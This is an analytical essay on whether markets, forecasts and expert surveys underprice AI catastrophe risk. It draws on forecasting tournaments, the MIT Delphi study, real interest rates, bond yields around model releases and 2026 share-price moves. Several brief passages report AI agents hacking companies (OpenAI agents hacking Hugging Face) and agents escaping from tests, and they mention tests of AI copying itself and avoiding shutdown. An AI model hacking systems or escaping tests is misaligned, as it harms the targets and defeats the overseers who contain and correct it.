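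Participants also said how they would divide an additional $10,000 and 100 additional researchers among existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share of each. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only in the post-tournament survey, and only when dividing a hypothetical $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. So even people who thought AI extinction quite unlikely considered the risk neglected relative to the others. That supports the case for underpricing, though the answers reflect budgets in 2022 and don't show how much should be spent in total.

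### How the early forecasts turned out

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's resolved forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

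The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, but this doesn't show that they were right about extinction. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The follow-up survey suggests that correcting for speed alone would close only part of the gap between the two groups. Superforecasters who assumed an early arrival of advanced AI raised their estimate about fourfold, to 1%, still below the experts' original 3%. The rest of the gap depends on what such systems would do once they existed, which a mathematics result cannot settle.

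The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, which it surveys repeatedly and compares with superforecasters and the public. In April and May 2026 it asked for forecasts of the longest software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The best model at the time could manage 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 from the superforecasters. The superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the experts by 2030. In 2022 superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts did, but that is no longer reliably the case.

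The panel also forecasts social harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two more of the world's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. The institute once misdescribed another of the panel's forecasts as a 23% probability that AI would follow a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The experts had forecast that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed that scenario. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, the institute corrected the wording after criticism.

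### The MIT study and its lower threshold

The highest figures come from a study that counts much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, with three rounds between September and November 2025 in which experts answered anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revised their own. Each expert rated only risks they knew about. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more if companies and governments took no new measures.

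A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after their pilot because some AI-related risks already cost more than that each year.

These thresholds differ a hundredfold in value. US agencies value a statistical life at $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to 10,000 deaths and a million deaths equivalent to $10 trillion. Two experts could therefore both answer 20% with very different harms in mind. The tournament's threshold was 10% of humanity, or about 800 million deaths. Its AI experts gave that a 0.35% chance by 2030, which is compatible with the Delphi results because the events are so different. Careless vocabulary adds to the confusion.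 In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

The experts answered a second time on the assumption that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
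|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The researchers told the experts to assume that the efforts to reduce the risk were cost-effective, and did not say what those efforts were. The answers show that experts think much of the risk is avoidable, but they are not evidence that anyone has found a cost-effective way to avoid it. If such measures exist and nobody is taking them, the risk is underpriced almost by definition.

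The estimates for the 18 risks cannot be added up to show that disaster is nearly certain, because a single event could belong to several categories. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and some had volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may worry more than other experts, and that people may be especially worried about their own specialism. The study also did not ask how likely the same harms would be without AI, which matters for long-standing problems such as inequality or environmental damage.

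### Why the two sides disagree

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptics and worried experts together to find out why their estimates differed so much. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the project. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the worried experts put it at 20%. The 22 participants spent weeks reading and debating each other's arguments, but neither side moved much towards the other.

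They also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even after a good deal of evidence over the next few years, so a benchmark based on either group is likely to stay contested.

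The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a severe fall in population or very low wellbeing within a thousand years. The sceptics mostly expected dangerous AI to come later and more gradually, leaving people time to respond. This difference in timing matters a great deal for this year's safety budget, because measures against a danger several centuries away can usually wait.

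### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. They consider three ways to estimate a risk. Insurers count similar past events, but there are none for human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physical theory and observation, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they think puts a number on a feeling and makes it look more precise than it is. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also complained to Scripps News that nobody can prove or disprove such claims.

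Good forecasting records do not fully answer the objection, because superforecasters earned theirs mostly on questions about fairly common events. A researcher would need hundreds of independent questions to tell whether someone's 1% should be 0.1%. Even with 300 independent events that each had a 1% chance, there would be a 5% chance that none of them happened. Forecasts of extinction can be scored only if it does not happen, so a forecast of 0% will always look accurate. This also limits what we can learn from prediction sites such as Metaculus, which collects forecasts from the public. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 its users gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three percentage points of that from AI.

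One reply is that governments cannot avoid judging the probability, even if only implicitly. If a measure costs $3 billion and would prevent half of a possible $2 trillion loss, a government that rejects it is acting as though the chance of the loss is below 0.3%. The objection also applies equally to low estimates, so someone who distrusts the researchers' 5% has no better reason to trust 0.01%. Grace and colleagues accept that expert forecasts are unreliable but argue that educated guesses are the best anyone has, and that policymakers should use them alongside other evidence.

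In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help whatever the true probability of catastrophe is. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that inventions can arrive quickly but organisations take decades to adopt them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Companies and regulators would therefore have time to find and correct problems with familiar tools such as audits, access limits and monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor favour stronger cyber-defences, incident reporting and other measures that help society withstand harm, and oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few developers. On this view, low spending on preparations for superintelligence is not evidence of underpricing, although low spending on ordinary safeguards might be.

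The argument relies on slow adoption, which offers less protection against criminals because they don't wait for regulatory approval. It may not help with accidents inside AI companies either. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked another company in summer 2026, which did not require any customer to adopt them first. Slow adoption by customers therefore cannot be the only safeguard, though the incident doesn't refute the normal-technology view, since better monitoring might have stopped it.

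### Better ways to ask

One way to make distant forecasts more testable is to tie them to events that will resolve soon. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe, C, at 2%, and sees a 20% chance that testers will catch a model secretly copying itself by 2028. Call that event A. If the forecaster would raise the estimate to 6% after A, consistency requires it to fall to 1% otherwise:

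P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A) = 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%

By 2028 anyone can see whether A happened and whether the forecaster changed the estimate as promised. A series of such questions would also show whether the forecaster is good at predicting warning signs, but it would not prove that 6% or 1% was right.

The tournament used another method, called reciprocal scoring, for questions beyond 2030. Forecasters gave their own estimates and predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored better when those predictions were close. The hope is that people who understand others' reasoning make better forecasts, and some evidence supports this for short-range questions.

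The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put AI extinction by 2100 at only 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. These estimates would favour the sceptics if the scores reflected general accuracy, but the expert group had only five people. The superforecasters' advantage over the experts also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with each other. Scoring people on how well they predict a group's opinion cannot reveal a mistake the whole group shares.

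Surveys and forecasting tournaments both need someone to think of the right question first. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that no one has yet thought of many possible AI disasters, so analysts cannot give them a probability. It proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible disasters while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be. The teams would repeat the process regularly, and decision-makers would combine the results. The proposal is based on the US requirement that insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, one of which was a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

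In their mathematical model, disasters arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size, so the total up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. An analyst who relies only on history would enter zero for any kind of disaster that has never happened. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the teams describe three new ones: a $50 billion loss with a yearly chance of 1 in 100, a $500 billion loss at 1 in 500, and a $2 trillion loss at 1 in 2,000. The expected loss rises from zero to $2.5 billion a year. Breaking a disaster into steps can lower an estimate too, if one of the steps turns out to be very unlikely.

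Keeping the teams separate matters because vivid details can make a story feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues do not claim that their process would remove the uncertainty. The underwriters would still have to guess the probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would apply to those guesses. But other people could check the reasoning step by step, and the results would be in dollars per year, which an insurer or a budget office can compare with what it already charges or spends.

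Forecasts would be evidence of underpricing if the forecasters with the best records on AI questions gave much higher probabilities of catastrophe than safety budgets or insurance terms imply. They would be evidence against it if those forecasters gave very low probabilities, and lowered them further as more capable systems arrived without the warning signs the forecasters had named in advance.

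## Interest rates

Someone who lends money for thirty years gives up spending now to spend later, which is pointless if humanity is extinct by then. Investors who came to expect extinction would therefore save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings. This makes interest rates one of the few prices that could reflect a fear of extinction, but so far there is little sign of it. Long-term rates have stayed far below what economic theory predicts for either an AI disaster or an AI boom, and bond yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models.

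The relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is the stated interest rate minus expected inflation. Economists can observe it fairly directly in the yields on inflation-linked government bonds. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys the bond today and holds it until it matures, so the yield falls when the price rises.

### From extinction risk to a bond yield

Suppose a saver gives up one unit of consumption today for a bond that pays 1 + r units next year. The saver survives to collect with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and discounts next year's wellbeing at a rate ρ out of impatience. If u′(C) is the wellbeing from a little extra consumption, the purchase is just worth making when

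u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × (1 − δ) × e^(−ρ) × u′(C₁)

When consumption grows at a rate g and risk aversion is γ, extra consumption next year is worth only e^(−γg) times as much as it is today. Substituting that in and taking logarithms gives, for small numbers,

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ

With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and a risk aversion of 1, the real interest rate is 3%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 4%. A bond that pays $100 in thirty years would then sell for about $30 instead of $41, because humanity would have only a 74% chance of surviving until then.

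People also save more when they are unsure how rich they will become, which lowers the rate by ½γ²σ², where σ is the standard deviation of growth. With a risk aversion of 2 and a standard deviation of 2%, this precautionary term is only 0.08 percentage points. If AI raised the standard deviation to 10%, the term would be 2 percentage points, enough to cancel the effect of an extra percentage point of growth.

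The risk of a disaster that people would survive lowers real interest rates, because a bond that still pays out is especially valuable to people who have become poorer. With a risk aversion of 2, a 1% yearly chance of permanently losing half of consumption lowers the real rate by about 3 points, whereas a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by 1 point. If investors saw a 0.75% yearly chance of extinction and a 0.25% chance of losing half their consumption, the real rate would be roughly the same as if they saw no risk of either.

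### Long timelines or a market error

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this rule to work out what investors believed about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They argued that the prospect of it should raise real rates whether it goes well or badly, because saving is pointless if AI will kill everyone, and people have little reason to go without now if it will make them rich later. With growth of 30% a year and no uncertainty, the rule gives a real rate of 31%.

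Actual rates were far below that. The US thirty-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the UK had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for another 30 to 50 years, or investors were making an enormous mistake. In the second case, they estimated that investors could make more than $1 trillion in US Treasury bonds alone. They thought trusting the market was a reasonable starting point, though they presented their argument as one model among several.

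Even a small chance of an AI boom can lower bond prices. Under the same assumptions, suppose there is a 10% chance that AI brings 30% annual growth for the next ten years. If it did, consumption would end up about 14 times as high, and an extra dollar would be worth very little. This possibility lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 9%, almost as much as a 10% chance of extinction would. Low long-term rates are therefore evidence about the combined chance of a boom or extinction, but can't distinguish between them.

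*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) compared real rates with professional growth forecasts, using survey data from 89 countries. When forecasters raised their expectation of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. The relationship was statistically clear, but changes in expected growth accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The data came from ordinary economies, so applying the result to 30% growth means extrapolating far beyond anything observed.

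"Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates" reports almost no direct evidence on interest rates and extinction, and relies on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. They do not show that savers respond in the same way to a disputed risk that everyone faces.

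Critics have mostly disputed the part of the argument about growth. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that AI could create new or much better goods, so a dollar might buy more happiness in the future than it does today. That would be a reason to save. Inequality could matter too, since people who expect AI to enrich only a few have reason to keep saving. The reply in the original argument was that wealthy investors have the most influence on interest rates, so rates should rise if they expect to become much richer. None of these objections applies to extinction, because nobody would be left to buy new goods or use their savings.

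The extinction half has a problem of scale. Spread evenly over time, most expert estimates would barely change a bond yield:

| Estimate | Chance per year | Effect on the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | +0.005 points |
| AI experts, 2022: 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | +0.04 points |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey: 5% within a century | 0.05% | +0.05 points |
| Jones's baseline: 1% in ten years | 0.1% | +0.1 points |
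| Worried experts, 2023: 20% by 2100 | 0.3% | +0.3 points |
| Made-up case: 10% in ten years | 1.05% | +1.05 points |

By comparison, the US ten-year real rate rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in 2022, from below −1% in March to 1.6% at the end of the year. Nobody could detect a 0.05-point effect of extinction risk in a series that moves this much. The rule also overestimated the level of rates. Assuming ordinary growth and no AI, it gave 3% when the actual thirty-year rate was about half that, so other forces must have been holding rates down. Low rates in 2022 were evidence against a large, near-term risk of extinction, but they were compatible with every expert estimate in the table.

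In March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) discussed why interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of rapid growth. If real rates do rise, there will be several possible explanations. Some economists expect AI to raise rates simply because companies need so much money for investment, and heavy government borrowing could have the same effect. Ageing populations and slower population growth also complicate comparisons with earlier decades.

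### Bond yields around AI releases

Many things besides AI affect the level of interest rates, so researchers have looked for changes in rates when AI news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around major model releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025.

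Yields fell around these dates, by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. The falls typically began ten to fifteen trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to some of the models. They lasted for about six weeks after the release.

Many other events moved bond yields in those three years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often chance alone would produce such a pattern. In one test they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured the yield changes around those dates. In another they kept the real dates but shifted the series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test requires weaker assumptions about when companies release models, but it has less data because it leaves out releases after early July 2025.

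They also divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI became earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases) around the time of release. The table gives p-values, the probabilities of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. These p-values already allow for the many bonds tested.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
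|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for releases that suggested faster progress, at least in the shorter window, and there is none for other releases. A third test found that yields fell most when the forecast date moved closer by the largest amount (p = 0.003), but this relationship was not statistically significant in the longer window (p = 0.441).

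The main pattern held when Andrews and Farboodi removed any single release, or controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. Removing certain combinations of two or three releases made it statistically insignificant, which is a weakness in a sample of 30. They found no comparable pattern in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares.

Oddly, yields fell on good news about AI progress but did not rise on bad news, perhaps because the bad news was not very bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence by 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

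If better AI makes either a boom or extinction more likely, Chow and colleagues' argument predicts that yields should rise, but they fell. Andrews and Farboodi worked out what investors would have to believe if they followed a version of the rule above. They found that the part of the yield that covers years more than a decade away fell by 0.098 percentage points per release. With a risk aversion of 2, that means expected annual growth fell by 0.049 points, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points, or some mixture of the two. An extreme outcome is either an existential disaster or a world so rich that financial assets stop mattering. Changes in uncertainty seemed to play almost no part.

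These estimates are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the estimated annual probability of an extreme outcome, either doom or abundance, falls by a total of 2.93 percentage points. A probability cannot drop below zero, so unless other news kept raising it between releases, investors in late 2022 must have put it at at least 2.93% a year, or about 26% per decade. Andrews and Farboodi accept that their estimates are surprisingly large and their assumptions restrictive, and they consider other explanations.

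### Open and closed models

Most of the releases in that study were closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to an earlier version of the study, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open models. Long-term yields fell by about ten basis points around closed releases and rose by about ten around open ones, so the overall effect of the 47 releases was close to zero.

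If yields reflected the chance of an extreme outcome, investors would have to think closed models made one less likely and open models made one more likely. They might think this because users can strip the safeguards from an open model. But open and closed models use much the same technology, and investors may just expect different companies to profit from them. Open models might also lead more firms to borrow for their own computers, which would push rates up. The rise in yields around open releases was harder to distinguish from chance than the fall around closed ones.

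Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast date for general AI closer and those that pushed it back. This conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. The two studies use different samples and methods. When Andrews and Farboodi added releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which are known for open models, their result weakened but did not disappear. There are so few releases that changing which ones are included can change which study's result looks convincing.

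### Why good AI news might lower yields

Government finances offer one explanation. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economist Hanno Lustig, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. When growth slows, US spending falls by only about eight cents for every dollar of lost revenue. They estimate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points, although they give a figure of 101 elsewhere in the article. On either figure, a slight improvement in expected growth would be enough to explain the movements in yields around AI releases.

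If that were the whole explanation, the cost of insuring against a US government default should also have fallen around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern of falls in the cost of five-year default insurance, even though five-year bond yields fell. Still, investors might expect public finances to improve in a way that affects inflation more than default.

Unequal gains from AI could also lower yields. Caleb Maresca's 2026 paper assumes that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. Other households fear for their wages and want safe savings, so they bid up the price of government bonds. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached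 the opposite result. In that model, a household's wealth when the technology arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. Whether rates rise or fall depends on who people expect to gain from AI, and how.

Ricardo Caballero's explanation, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, is more optimistic about ordinary households. Rich people save a larger share of their wealth, so an AI boom that makes them richer increases the supply of savings and lowers interest rates. Low rates then support high share prices and more investment in AI. On this account, yields can fall even if almost everyone expects to consume more.

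Andrews and Farboodi's data cannot be used to tell which of these is right. The movements in yields suggest that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy, since government bonds have no direct connection with AI companies. But they are poor evidence of what investors think about extinction. A fall in yields might mean that investors had become less afraid of it, but at least three other good explanations don't require them to have considered it.

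### No payout after extinction

Shares, options and insurance contracts cannot fill this gap, because none of them pays anyone after extinction. Take two assets, A and B, that make their payments on the same future date. Let q be the chance of extinction before then, and let a and b be what the payments are worth today if people are certain to survive. Then

price of A ÷ price of B = (1 − q)a ÷ (1 − q)b = a ÷ b

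The chance of extinction cancels out when the two prices are compared. If investors raised q from zero to 10%, both prices would fall by 10% and their ratio would stay the same. The change can be detected only by comparing the value of money now with the value of money later, which is why the argument about extinction has centred on interest rates.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether yields had moved only because investors revised the chance of extinction or of boundless wealth. They compared ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-linked ones that mature on the same date. If those revisions were the only cause, the ratio of the two prices would have stayed constant. The ratio rose for longer bonds, and the rise was marginally significant at maturities of nine years or more, so something else must have changed. Lower expected inflation is one possible explanation.

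Prediction markets on extinction fail for the same reason. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2030 will never pay anyone, so it is worth nothing however likely extinction is. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives is effectively a bond, because it pays whenever someone is around to collect. With four years to run and a 3% interest rate, it should cost about 89 cents. If everyone came to believe there was a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, both its price and that of an ordinary bond should drop to about 80 cents. A trader who compared the two prices would wrongly conclude that investors considered survival certain.

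The economist Bryan Caplan avoids the problem by paying the pessimist first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes giving Greg Colburn $250. Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan made a similar bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. The Colburn bet is in effect a loan at a real interest rate of around 20% a year. A pessimist who can borrow at a lower rate does better with an ordinary loan, however likely they think the end is, because that loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. People can therefore be very worried about AI and still be right to refuse such a bet. The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to have the money in 2030, which limits how large these bets can be.

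Markets can price disasters that leave survivors. For instance, a contract on whether a cyber-attack will shut down a national power grid could pay out normally as long as the exchange and the courts kept working. Such prices would help people estimate the risk of recoverable disasters, and perhaps spot warning signs of something worse.

### Cowen's challenge

In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post, Tyler Cowen urges people who predict doom to buy put options, which pay when share prices fall below a set level. If they reply that markets are bad at pricing distant risks, he says, the options must be cheap and they have all the more reason to buy. He gives little weight to the shares they own, because a person can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on those.

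A put pays out on an AI disaster only if the danger becomes obvious before the option expires. Suppose an investor sees a 1% yearly chance of extinction and thinks that, in one case in four, share prices would halve months beforehand. A one-year put covering losses beyond 30% would pay 20% of the portfolio's value in those cases, so the protection against an AI disaster is worth 0.05% of the portfolio a year. If sellers charge slightly more than ordinary crashes justify, the extra charge cancels that benefit, and the investor can consistently believe in the risk and decline the trade.

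Falling share prices may also be the wrong thing to bet on. People who fear AI usually expect it to become very powerful, which tends to be good for AI companies until the AI goes wrong. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as buying Nvidia, and that it paid off well. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* adds that a short seller, who profits when a price falls, has to withstand every price move before then, and so can run out of money despite being right in the end.

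The challenge works better against people who expect gradual harm. *You can't really bet on doom*, a reply to Cowen and Caplan, agrees that a slow catastrophe would probably hurt AI companies, which makes betting against them reasonable. Hindustan Times suggests buying protection against defaults by regional banks, since smaller firms are more exposed to hacking and fraud. Someone who confidently predicts several years of worsening AI-enabled crime but cannot name an investment that would profit from it should perhaps be less confident.

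Interest rates put people worried about AI in a more difficult position. If AI will bring either extinction or explosive growth, the simple rule implies that long-term rates should rise, so worried people could bet against long-term bonds without knowing which will happen. Cowen himself has predicted that AI will push real rates up for a considerable time. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira, who hosts a show about AI doom, defends himself on share prices but calls the segment on interest rates "Where Cowen Has Me".

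Even so, this bet could easily have lost money. A twenty-year bond with no interest payments gains about 2% when its yield falls by ten basis points. Yields fell by roughly that much around the average release in Andrews and Farboodi's study, so anyone betting against such bonds on those dates would have lost money. The trade also pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the profit. Traders normally correct a mispriced bond because they expect to profit, but someone who expects sudden extinction expects no such reward. Borrowing at low rates avoids this problem because the borrower gets the money upfront, and Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists could do this to fund AI safety work now.

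Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI who was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. Such borrowing would make little sense for most of them, because a 20% chance of extinction by 2100 justifies paying only about 0.3 percentage points more for a loan, which is less than the gap between the rates a typical household and the government pay. Their failure to borrow is good evidence that they don't believe the end is a few years away, but very little evidence about whether they believe in a risk of a few percent this century, which would be large enough to matter for public spending.

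An interest rate that reflected the risk correctly would show that savers were not making a forecast error, but AI developers would still not have to pay for the damage they might do to everyone else.

Long-term real interest rates would suggest underpricing if they stayed where they were while forecasters with good records put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% or more, and there was no sign that other forces were holding rates down. A rise in these rates whenever news made extinction seem more likely would be evidence against underpricing, provided that changes in growth forecasts, government borrowing and default risk were too small to explain it.

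## Share prices and the Anthropic listing

Share prices are more specific than bond yields because they show which businesses investors expect to gain or lose from a piece of news. But two episodes in autumn 2026 reveal little about how likely investors think a catastrophe is. In September, chipmakers' shares fell sharply after the heads of three AI companies called for slower progress on safety grounds, but investors were worried mostly about spending on chips. In November, investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had first proposed to charge, despite its warning about human extinction. Those buyers had reasons to ignore an extinction risk even if they believed in it.

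### The September sell-off

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He warned that within six to twelve months AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, said they agreed.

AI shares fell around the world on Monday, though some recovered part of their losses during the day. Most of the early figures below come from The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). The closing figures come from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield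 Pressure*.

| 14 September 2026 | Largest fall reported during the day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Nasdaq 100 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Philadelphia chip index | about 6% | 5.9% |
| Nvidia | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| SoftBank | 13.2% | 10.7% |

There was a separate reason for SoftBank's shares to fall. The Japanese group has a large investment in OpenAI, and Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027.

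The S&P 500 lost 0.5% that day, but more of its shares rose than fell. Adobe, ServiceNow and Workday, which had dropped earlier because investors feared that AI companies would take their business, gained between 4% and 7.4%. If investors had become much more afraid of a disaster that would damage the whole economy, most shares should have fallen. The pattern looks more like investors changing their view of how fast AI would advance.

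Analysts explained the share price moves in terms of lost business and said little about harm to the public. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Roytburg, for *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026), that if progress slowed, companies such as Microsoft and Google could stop building data centres and profit from the ones they had. Nvidia would lose orders. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were all up that morning. Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote asked who would pay the leases and debts on data centres if demand slowed, and the analysts in CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* also talked about AI spending.

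Other news makes the size of the effect uncertain. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% that day, oil prices rose, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates two days later. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before 2008, suspected that the safety warnings were meant to hide slowing growth. Investors who agreed with him had reason to sell AI shares even if they did not believe the warnings.

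An investor might also take a call for a slowdown as a sign that the danger of catastrophe is greater than it seemed, or that companies are now more likely to prevent it. Chip shares could fall in either case.

Cybersecurity shares came closest to reflecting a fear of harm. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose on Monday and were among the biggest gainers in the Nasdaq 100 over the week, along with Zscaler and Fortinet, according to Asianet Newsable's *ZS, CRWD, PANW Stock In Focus*. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, said he was far less worried about AI ending humanity than about security failures that cost companies money. But a cybersecurity company's share price depends on what customers will pay for protection and does not include the losses of people who are poorly protected.

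Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in market value on 14 and 15 September but had recovered by the end of the month. Amodei and Altman had stressed that a slower pace would not mean less investment, and traders were excited about a new AI assistant from Meta. The loss was far too large to be a reasonable price for the damage Amodei described. Even a 10% chance of $500 billion in damage, all of it to companies in the index, would justify a loss of only $50 billion.

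### The July disclosures

Investors reacted less visibly to attacks by AI agents than to talk of an AI slowdown. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other developers then found that their own agents had escaped from tests. The Philadelphia chip index fell 29% between 22 June and 29 July, but most of that period came before OpenAI's disclosure. On 14 September, Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) described the index as heading for its worst one-day fall since 1 July, so it apparently had no day as bad after the disclosure until then.

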